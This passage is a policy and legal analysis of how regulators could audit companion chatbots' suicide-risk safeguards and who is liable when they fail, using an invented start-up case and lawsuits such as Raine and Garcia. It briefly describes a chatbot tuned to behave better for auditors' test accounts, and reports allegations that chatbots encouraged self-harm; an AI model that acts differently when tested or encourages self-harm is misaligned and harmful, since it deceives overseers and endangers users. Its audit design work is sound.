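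The second level is test accounts, which are needed because a company can have flawless paperwork and a chatbot that misses most indirect disclosures. The auditor uses the product as a customer would and sends it conversations for which the correct response is known. The auditor can then check whether the three-hourly notice appears, whether the crisis link works, and how often the product responds properly to each kind of disclosure in the test. The operator doesn't have to reveal how any layer of the product works.

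The operator must not be able to recognize the auditor's test accounts. In 2015, American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to detect an emissions test and run more cleanly during it. A chatbot operator could similarly make its chatbot behave better for accounts registered in the auditor's name. Even without cheating, results from new accounts can mislead because these accounts have no history, while a real user may have spent eight months with a companion that remembers their conversations. An auditor therefore needs some accounts that testers have used for weeks before the test begins.

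In a secret test, a convincing disclosure may reach the operator's human reviewers, who may even call the emergency services. The auditor could leave a sealed list of test accounts with the regulator and give the operator's duty staff a number to call before they involve anyone outside. To test the protections for minors, an adult has to pose as a 15-year-old, which may break the app's terms of use. A law that relies on such tests should protect the people who run them in good faith.

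Test accounts can't show how often the system fails with real users, because the auditor writes the messages. To measure that, the auditor needs the third level of access, a protected sample of real conversations. Clinicians read the sample in a secure setting and compare their judgments with what the system did. Slingshot AI's study of Ash used roughly this method.

The auditor has to draw the sample, or at least specify exactly how the operator's software draws it, because the operator could otherwise leave out conversations that make it look bad. Checking a claim then takes little reading. Suppose B tells Colorado that its referral accuracy is 90%, and the auditor has clinicians read 100 referrals chosen at random. If the claim were true, they would find 83 or fewer correct referrals only about 2% of the time. B's real accuracy is 30%, so they would find about 30, which would clearly show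 that the claim is false.

Estimating how many people a system missed is harder, because real cases are rare among unflagged conversations. The table shows the level of access suited to each claim.

| The operator's claim | Documents | Test accounts | Sample of real conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| We have a protocol | Enough | Unnecessary | Unnecessary |
| The referral appears and its link works | Show the design | Enough for the cases and devices tested | Shows past failures, if the log records what appeared |
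| 90% of our referrals go to people at risk | Show how the operator calculated it | Can't establish it | About 100 referrals expose a large exaggeration |
| We miss few people at risk | Show whether the operator looked | Only for disclosures like those in the test | Needs a very large sample, and stays uncertain for hidden risk |
| Last March's update didn't weaken the safeguard | Enough only if the old results are sound | Only if the auditor also tested before March | Possible if conversations from both periods still exist |

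None of the state reports gives outside auditors the third kind of access. The phrase "source materials, records" in Colorado's draft seems broad enough to include transcripts, but the draft doesn't specify how the department would protect them.

### Whose conversations are they?

The people in the sample may have told the chatbot things they have told nobody else. Removing names and addresses gives them only limited protection, because someone who writes about a divorce, a rare illness and a job at the town's only pharmacy can probably still be identified. Asking for consent respects users, but those who agree may differ from those who refuse, and people in crisis may be the most likely to refuse.

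A workable arrangement would keep the conversations on the operator's servers, in a closed system that the auditor controls during the review. Clinicians would see only the part of a conversation they need for their judgment and could not copy it. The system would log every conversation a reviewer opened. The auditor would take away totals and coded labels but no text. Even totals can identify someone in a small service. For example, if an app contacted the emergency services only once last year, the user's neighbors may know who it was for. A published report should therefore leave out very small numbers.

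The reviewers also need instructions for cases where a user seems to be in danger now. They can't reply to the user, and they may be reading the conversation weeks later. The operator should agree in advance on who receives such a case and how quickly.

Deleting conversations protects users but destroys evidence. If an operator erases conversations after 30 days, nobody can check in August whether its January referrals were accurate. Keeping everything for two years would allow that check but weaken every user's privacy. The operator could instead save a small random sample each month, encrypt it, forbid any other use and delete it when the verification period ends. Several hundred referrals a year would be enough to check the accuracy figure.

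### Trade secrets

NetChoice wants detection techniques, safeguard methods and red-team results (findings from testers who deliberately try to make a system fail) to stay confidential, partly as trade secrets. The argument is persuasive for a classifier's trigger phrases or live test conversations.

However, nobody can evade a detector by learning its error rate, for example that it misses 40% of indirect disclosures. The same is true of the number of tests, the type of user they covered and the date of the model version. If operators could withhold all red-team results, the public would see the referral count without the figures that explain it. The state could publish the rates and give the regulator and auditor the rest of the results in confidence.

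The part of Colorado's draft on automated decisions requires a developer that withholds information to name its legal authority for doing so. If the reason is a trade secret, the developer must still supply enough information to meet its duty in a form that doesn't reveal the secret. The rule on chatbot reports only makes the figures subject to the act's trade-secret limitation. Adding the automated-decision requirements to that rule would stop an operator from omitting a figure without explanation.

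### Who pays the auditor?

An auditor that depends on the operator for its next contract has a reason to be lenient. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that issued mortgage securities paid credit rating agencies to rate them, and the agencies gave their top grade to many securities that later failed. Verification organizations that compete for AI companies' business could face the same temptation, because each company could choose the most lenient one.

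A regulator can weaken this link by assigning auditors from an approved list and paying them from a fund that all operators pay into. It can also bar an auditor from selling the operator advice on how to pass, and require the auditor to disclose investments and recent jobs in the industry. These safeguards matter because few people know how to test a chatbot's response to suicide risk, and they often work for companies that sell chatbots, as VERA-MH's makers do.

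An auditor's independence also depends on its contract with the operator. If the operator can stop an audit halfway or veto its publication, the public will see mostly good results. The auditor should therefore register each audit with the regulator before it starts, as researchers do with clinical trials, and file the result whether the operator passes or fails. Registration also reveals when an operator has tried several auditors before obtaining a certificate.

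## Who is responsible when the safeguard fails?

Suppose a start-up runs a companion app on a language model that it licenses from a large developer. On 1 March 2027, the developer releases a new version, which it describes as warmer and faster, and the start-up switches to it the same day. The start-up tests only explicit statements of suicidal thoughts, which both versions handle well. Nobody has measured how well they recognize indirect disclosures, and the new version recognizes only 50 out of 100, down from 80 for the old one. On 20 March, a support worker passes on three complaints that the app has become cheerful about everything, and no one follows them up. Over the next two weeks, a 22-year-old user writes to the app about being a burden and giving away things she loves. The app never mentions a crisis service. On 3 April she attempts suicide and survives with serious injuries. The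 start-up goes back to the old version on 12 April.

This case is invented, but a real lawsuit also blames an update. In Shamblin v. OpenAI, the plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT, after its upgrade to GPT-4o, caused the mental illness and suicide of a 23-year-old user, according to McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025). OpenAI both built the model and offered it to the public. When two companies split those roles, someone has to determine what each owed the user.

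### Who counts as the operator?

The start-up is an operator in all four states considered here. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1700* defines an operator as anyone who "operates for or provides an AI companion to a user", which plainly describes the start-up. The developer provides a model to the start-up, which isn't a user because only people who use a companion for personal purposes count as users. But the definition also names the affiliates, subsidiaries and beneficial owners of a business. If the developer had bought a stake in the start-up, the attorney general could argue that the developer was an operator too. The developer would reply that an owner is an operator only if it provides the companion itself, and the grammar of the definition allows either reading.

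A court would probably reject the argument that the developer also makes the platform available under the California Legislature's definition. The injured user's lawyer could say that the start-up's app can't run without the developer's model, but the same reasoning would cover the company that rents servers to the start-up.

The Oregon Legislative Assembly added anyone who "controls" a companion. That word fits the start-up better than the developer, because the start-up chose the model, wrote the system prompt and can switch the companion off. The developer also has some control, since it decides how the model behaves and when to retire each version.

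Colorado's legislature changed its definition of an operator twice. As introduced, Colorado General Assembly's *HB26-1263* (2026) covered only a person that "develops and makes publicly available" a conversational service. This left a gap because the start-up could say that somebody else had developed the important part, and the developer could say that it had never offered a companion to the public. The House changed the definition to cover anyone who makes the service publicly available or controls access to it. In May, Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Committee of Reference Amendment* (2026) restored the original wording and added anyone who offers such a service to a consumer. According to the summary in Colorado General Assembly's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (2026), the act the governor signed on 29 May contains that two-part definition,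 so the start-up is an operator regardless of who built the model.

The August draft from the Colorado Department of Law may also cover a developer that sells or licenses a finished companion to the start-up. It probably doesn't cover a developer that licenses only a model, because the developer must offer a conversational service, which the draft describes as one that consumers get directly through a product. The department could clarify this by adding one example.

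For automated decisions about things like loans and housing, the same draft requires a company in the middle of the supply chain to obtain the developer's documentation and pass it on. The chatbot rules have no such requirement, so they don't entitle the start-up to learn that a new version responds differently to distress.

### What a contract can shift

A contract between the two companies can't transfer the statutory duty, because neither the attorney general nor the injured user signed it, but it can decide who pays in the end. The start-up might obtain an indemnity, which is a promise to reimburse it for losses that a model update causes. It might also ask for notice of changes, self-harm test results for each version, and access to the old version for several months.

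A small customer will rarely get much of this. Large suppliers tend to offer standard terms that make the customer responsible for its own product and cap what the supplier pays. Those terms may require the start-up to indemnify the developer instead, which is worth little once the start-up is bankrupt. An injured user who needs years of medical care therefore has a strong reason to sue the developer, and she has to do so under ordinary injury law.

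### Does one missed disclosure break the law?

Even the old version missed one in five indirect disclosures. The law can be read to require only that the operator have a reasonable protocol, in which case those misses may all have been lawful, or to require that the protocol work, in which case each one may have been a violation.

| State | Words for a duty to keep a reasonable protocol | Words for a duty to make it work |
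|---|---|---|
| New York | "reasonable efforts for detecting and addressing" | The companion itself "contains" the protocol |
| California | "maintains a protocol" | "preventing the production" of suicide content; a referral "if the user expresses" ideation |
| Oregon | "has a protocol" | The protocol "prevents" encouraging content |
| Washington | "reasonable methods" | "maintains and implements" |

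The New York State Senate's wording is that a companion "contains" a protocol, so the protocol has to be part of the running product and not just a document on file. However, it is only a protocol for making reasonable efforts.

The practical argument for the reasonable-protocol reading is that no detector catches everyone. The operator in the earlier example missed 150 of its million weekly users. At $1,000 per miss, it would owe $150,000 a week, even though its system may be as good as anyone can build. Colorado's sponsors seem to have intended something more lenient. AM 1460 The Answer's *Colorado House advances bill restricting AI chatbots* reports that Representative Sean Camacho told a committee that the bill's requirements rested on "reasonable measures".

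The remedies support the opposing argument. California and Oregon let an injured person sue and set damages for each violation. A missed disclosure might injure someone, but a badly written document rarely does, so a right to sue over the document alone would be nearly useless.

A court could take a sensible position between these by reading "maintains a protocol" as keeping the protocol in working order, as one maintains a lift or a boiler. A single miss would then be lawful if the system performed as well as its tests predicted. The start-up would still be liable, because it ran for six weeks with a detector that missed half of all indirect disclosures and had not tested for them. No court appears to have ruled on the question.

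### Penalties and private suits

In New York, the attorney general can seek a court order and penalties of up to $15,000 a day, which go into a suicide prevention fund, according to Mitrani, in *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*. The law doesn't explicitly let users sue. If the state treated the 42 days between the update and the rollback as one continuing violation, the start-up could owe up to

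42 × $15,000 = $630,000.

That might close a start-up. A company with hundreds of millions of users would hardly notice it.

| State | Who can act | What they can get |
|---|---|---|
| New York | Attorney general | Court order; up to $15,000 a day |
| California | Injured person | Court order; actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater; lawyers' fees |
| Oregon | Injured person | The same, though the court decides whether to award fees |
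| Washington | State or injured person, through the Consumer Protection Act | Remedies under that act |
| Colorado | State, for a deceptive trade practice | Up to $5,000 per violation |

The $1,000 minimum per violation in the California and Oregon acts matters most to people with small losses, since the injured user's hospital bills would exceed $1,000 on the first day. Neither act defines how to count violations. If she sent twelve messages that should have led to a referral, the minimum could be $12,000, or $1,000 if the faulty protocol counts as one violation. Both acts also require that her injury resulted from the violation, which is harder to prove than the violation itself.

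Gluck reports that Washington enforces its law through the state's Consumer Protection Act, with a private right to sue. That right may not help someone who suffers a personal injury, because the act limits private suits to injuries to business or property, and Washington's supreme court has held that personal injuries don't qualify. The second section of Oregon's act sets a $1,000 minimum for statutory damages, which Gluck's overview attributes to Washington instead.

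The Colorado figure comes from Colorado General Assembly's *HB 26-1263* (2026), a fiscal note written shortly before the last amendments.

### Enforcement so far

No state appears to have announced a penalty under a companion chatbot law as of early December 2026. Attorneys general have instead sued OpenAI, the largest operator, on other grounds. Those of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed in their own state courts on 14 October, and Florida's had done so in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes the main charge as making unfounded safety claims about harmful products, particularly to parents. Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska can't yet use their own companion chatbot laws.

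The eight states share lawyers, and long passages of their complaints are identical. Because they filed separately, nine state courts will consider many of the same claims and may well disagree.

A claim about false statements partly avoids the difficulty of deciding what protocol is reasonable. The state has to show what the company told the public and that it was untrue or misleading. The start-up is exposed to such a claim because California and Oregon require it to publish the details of its protocol. If the published protocol promises a full test before each release, the switch on 1 March made that promise false, and a prosecutor can prove it from the start-up's own records.

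### When is a chatbot a product?

The California and Oregon acts leave other legal duties in place, so the injured user can also sue for negligence and product liability. The user can bring these claims against the developer, because they don't depend on who counts as an operator. Negligence means failing to take reasonable care. Under strict product liability, a company that sells a defective product is liable for injuries the product causes, even if the company was careful.

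The best-known ruling comes from Garcia v. Character Technologies, a suit Sewell Setzer's mother brought in federal court in Florida. The defendants relied on the traditional view that software isn't a product and argued that Character.AI was a service (McWaters and Stubblefield, 2026). In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss the case on that ground. She treated the app as a product for claims that arose from its defects "rather than ideas or expressions within the app" (quoted in Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*).

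The line between design and content matters in the start-up's case. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) lists defaults, reinforcement loops and a lack of safeguards among the design features at issue in such rulings. A detector that misses indirect disclosures fits easily on that list. A single sentence agreeing that the user was a burden looks more like content, so her lawyers would present it as an example of the product's behavior.

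Liability can also depend on whether the user was physically injured. A federal court in New York dismissed claims based on addiction to online platforms because the state's law requires physical injury for product liability, according to Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*. The user in this example has physical injuries, but someone who suffered only months of worsening despair might have no product liability claim in New York.

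The law is unsettled on whether a model that a business licenses over the internet is itself a product. If it is, the usual rule for components would apply. The supplier of a component is liable if the component itself is defective, or if the supplier took a substantial part in fitting it into the final product and this made the product defective. A developer that only gave the start-up access to a general-purpose model has a fair defense, but that defense is much weaker if the developer's engineers helped design the companion.

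The Garcia case offers a little guidance because the suit also named Google, and Conway let those claims proceed. Tech Justice Law Project, which represented Garcia, describes the grounds as significant assistance to Character.AI and actual knowledge of the product's harms. But Google's alleged role went well beyond selling a license. Campbell (2025), in *Federal judge allows lawsuit that blames Bay Area company's AI chatbot*, says the claim concerns Google's part in developing the product.

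In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle the case before trial, along with suits by families in other states, on terms they didn't disclose. Conway, the trial judge, had ruled only that the claims could go forward. Her ruling doesn't bind other courts, and it didn't decide whether the chatbot caused Setzer's death.

### Raine and the California cases

Raine v. OpenAI could take these questions further. Matthew and Maria Raine allege that ChatGPT encouraged and even instructed their son Adam in self-harm, according to Tyson & Mendes' *Raine v. OpenAI*. They also claim that ChatGPT failed to perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect (*AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*, 2026). That test suits a missed disclosure rather well, because a customer who may not know what a classifier is can still say whether a companion advertised as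 caring should notice two weeks of despair.

In February 2026, a San Francisco court ordered that twelve cases against OpenAI be coordinated, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). The order in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) covers Shamblin, the suit about an upgrade. Coordination puts the cases before one judge, who can decide the questions they share once for all of them. Tech Justice Law and its partners filed four more suits in October and expect them to be added to the coordinated cases. No court appears to have ruled on the merits of Raine or any of the other cases.

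In a related case, the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself, is suing OpenAI in federal court over his death. A separate state case concerns hers. In April, Judge Richard Seeborg refused to pause the federal case because he doubted that the state case would resolve every issue in it, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). The decision was procedural, but it shows that the same chatbot conversations can raise a separate question of causation for each death.

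### Free speech and Section 230

Companies have two defenses that could end a case before anyone examines the product. One is the First Amendment. In Garcia, the court allowed Character.AI to rely on its users' right to receive speech but was not prepared to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech, according to the National Law Review. The question is now before another federal court in Florida, where a woman whose husband died in the 2025 shooting at Florida State University says that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports her reply to OpenAI's First Amendment defense.

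A court could find that chatbot replies are speech and still let the injured user's claim proceed. She objects mainly to something the app failed to do, and a requirement to show a crisis number regulates very little of what the companion may say. The free-speech defense would be stronger against a law that bars a chatbot from discussing suicide at all.

The other defense is Section 230 of the federal Communications Decency Act, which protects online services from liability as the publisher of information that someone else provided. This fits a forum that hosts users' posts, but a chatbot's reply comes from the company's own model, so it is hard to identify another provider. A company could argue that the model only recombines text other people wrote, but the same argument would apply to most authors. In litigation over social media, a California judge has allowed claims about some design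 features to proceed despite Section 230 and ruled out claims about others. No court appears to have decided how the section applies to text that a language model generates.

### Would a referral have changed anything?

The injured user's hardest task is to prove causation. Courts traditionally treated suicide as the person's own act, so they did not treat anyone else's carelessness as its legal cause. They made exceptions where the defendant had a duty to prevent the suicide or had caused the person's state of mind, and the user's lawyers would have to rely on one of these.

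She also has to show that a working safeguard would probably have made a difference. Some of this is open to measurement. The new version misses 50 indirect disclosures in 100 and the old one missed 20. If the new version also misses everything the old one did, the update accounts for

(50 − 20) / 50 = 60%

of its misses. That is more likely than not, the usual standard in a civil case.

The next step is much weaker, because about 40% of the Koko users who saw a plain list of crisis services and answered the follow-up reported using one. If we generously assume that every contact would have prevented an attempt, the old version would have had a 24% chance (0.6 × 0.4) of preventing hers.

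Her case could differ from the average. If she had called a crisis line the year before, or had told a friend that she wished someone would ask, a jury could reasonably conclude that a question would have helped. She also wrote over two weeks, so the old version would have had several chances. But these figures explain why plaintiffs in the real cases focus on what the chatbot did, such as encouraging a user or keeping them talking, and say less about missing referrals.

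A high number of referrals may not protect a company from liability. In its answer to the Raines' lawsuit, OpenAI denied causing Adam's death and said ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. A jury may give that number little weight if it finds that ChatGPT also encouraged his suicide. It may also ask why ChatGPT did not change its behavior after detecting the danger so many times.

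### What the records would prove

Test results would show whether the safeguard got worse and who could have known. If the developer had tested indirect disclosures, seen performance drop and not told its customers, the user would have a good claim for failure to warn. If it had never tested them, her lawyers would argue that a careful developer would have done so. The start-up's perfect score on explicit statements would help it against a claim about an explicit statement, but would help very little in this case because the user's disclosure was indirect.

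The change log would link her conversations to the new version, but it might also help the start-up defend itself. If the log showed a full test, a small drop within the margin of error, and a clinician's signature, the start-up could argue that it had taken reasonable care and been unlucky.

The ignored complaints are the most damaging evidence against the start-up. Before 20 March, it could truthfully say that it did not know anything was wrong. After that, it had two weeks to look. Juries punish this kind of neglect, but California requires clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud for punitive damages, and three unread complaints are probably just carelessness. A written decision to keep the new version because users rated it more highly would be stronger grounds for punitive damages.

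The real complaints already rely on such material. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the eight states cite whistleblowers and internal critics to show that OpenAI should have known of the dangers. The Raines' amended complaint alleges that the company twice relaxed its rules for conversations about self-harm in the year before Adam died.

Breaking a safety statute can also help prove negligence. California law presumes a lack of care when someone violates a statute and causes the kind of injury it was meant to prevent. New York's courts have a similar doctrine, so a user there might rely on the companion law in a negligence suit even though she can't sue under it directly.

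### Does looking for risk create liability?

A lawyer might advise the start-up to look less hard for people it missed. If it never samples unflagged conversations, it has no list of those people that could be read to a jury. Better detection seems to take away a defense, because the start-up could no longer say it didn't know about them.

The worry that monitoring could increase a company's liability has some basis. In the Florida State University case, OpenAI is arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Better monitoring makes an argument like that harder to sustain. Edelson PC's *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), a complaint in another case, begins with negligent entrustment, which means supplying something dangerous to a person who the supplier knows, or should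 know, is likely to misuse it. A record of warnings would help show that the supplier knew or should have known.

Deliberate ignorance is a poor defense. Negligence covers what a company should have known, and by 2027 the operator of a companion app can hardly claim that suicidal users were unforeseeable. The statutes also require detection, so an operator that avoids looking for these users, to avoid creating evidence against itself, is already breaking the law. An operator is in the worst position if it flags a user and does nothing. That is a reason to connect the detector to a response rather than switch it off, which would only hide the problem.

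The incentive is strongest for voluntary work, such as having clinicians read thousands of conversations to find missed cases. Existing law gives some protection. Under the federal rules of evidence, a plaintiff can't use a later repair to prove negligence or a defect, so the rollback on 12 April should not count against the start-up in federal court. California has a similar rule for negligence, but the state's supreme court decided in 1974 that the rule doesn't apply to strict product liability.

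A safe harbor would go further by protecting a company from some liability if it meets set conditions. California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have given developers with a certificate from an outside body a defense to some injury claims. That is a lot of protection to give for a certificate, because a certified model could later fail in a way nobody tested. A successful defense would also have left the injured user to bear her own losses.

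Hospitals offer a better model. Federal law keeps their confidential analyses of medical errors out of most lawsuits, but patients' records can still be used as evidence. A chatbot law could similarly protect an operator's search for missed disclosures, provided that the operator corrects any problems it finds by a set deadline. The user would still have her transcript and the change log as evidence. The protection should end if the operator knows of a serious failure and doesn't fix it. Otherwise, a company could keep a bad test result out of court by filing it as safety research.

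### Who shaped the laws?

How much of this liability a company faces depends on a law's definitions and remedies, and industry has tried to influence both. In March 2026, Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* compared bills in Colorado, Hawaii, Arizona, Georgia, Nebraska and Idaho. All six closely resembled Oregon's law but limited how victims could sue, and the most restrictive let only the attorney general enforce the law. All except Georgia's also exempted chatbots inside another service, which critics thought could benefit Google and Meta. All of these states except Arizona have since passed a companion chatbot law.

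Google publicly supported the bills in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona, and its representative proposed changes to the text at a hearing in Hawaii. An official of the Chamber of Progress, a trade group that includes Google, denied having seen a model bill but agreed that Google had been consistent about the provisions it wanted. In September, *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reported that the company was also pushing for loopholes. This is good evidence of Google's influence, but it doesn't establish who wrote the first draft.

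Tech Oversight's *OpenAI's Mass Shooter Problem, Colorado Passes Big Tech's Chatbot Bill* calls Colorado's act a bill "written by Google lobbyists". Tech Oversight campaigns against the industry, so its word alone isn't enough. KUNC's *AI chatbots operating in Colorado would have to take steps* (2026) noted that no company had registered to lobby against the bill, but this was eight days after its introduction, so it is weak evidence that the industry was content with the bill.

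Cynthia Montoya, whose daughter Juliana died in 2023, told the first hearing on Colorado's chatbot bill that "no bill is better than this bill", according to Kiowa County Press' *Parents say Colorado chatbot bill wouldn't do enough to protect kids*. She later asked the governor to veto it. Like other parents, she objected to the "technically feasible" standard in the Miami Herald, and she said companies unable to protect children should keep their products off the shelves.

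Colorado has since moved somewhat closer to her position. The Senate amendment narrowed the exemption for chatbots inside other software so that it doesn't cover features designed for emotional companionship or features of a social media platform. Under the August draft, when the department judges what is technically feasible, it would consider whether the operator could have chosen not to deploy the service. If that factor survives in the final rules, an operator can't easily defend a dangerous companion chatbot by showing that nobody knows how to make it safe. But the factor applies to sexual content shown to minors, not to the suicide protocol.

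### Could federal law displace the state laws?

Congress can override, or preempt, state laws, but it doesn't appear to have done so for companion chatbots as of early December 2026. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. JD Supra's *New York Laws “RAISE” the Bar in Addressing AI Safety* points out that such an order lacks the preemptive force of an act of Congress, though it may lead states to adjust their timetables. The order also called for a federal law that would leave state child safety rules in place. The companion chatbot laws also protect adults, so an exception for children would preserve only part of them.

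For now, operators have to comply with the state laws in force. A company that wants to avoid a state law has to persuade a court that the law conflicts with the Constitution or an existing federal statute. Section 230 is the most likely statute, because it expressly overrides inconsistent state law.

A future act of Congress might override the state chatbot statutes but leave ordinary injury law in place, as many federal safety laws do. The injured user would lose the $1,000 minimum in damages available in California or Oregon, but she could still sue both companies for negligence and defective design.
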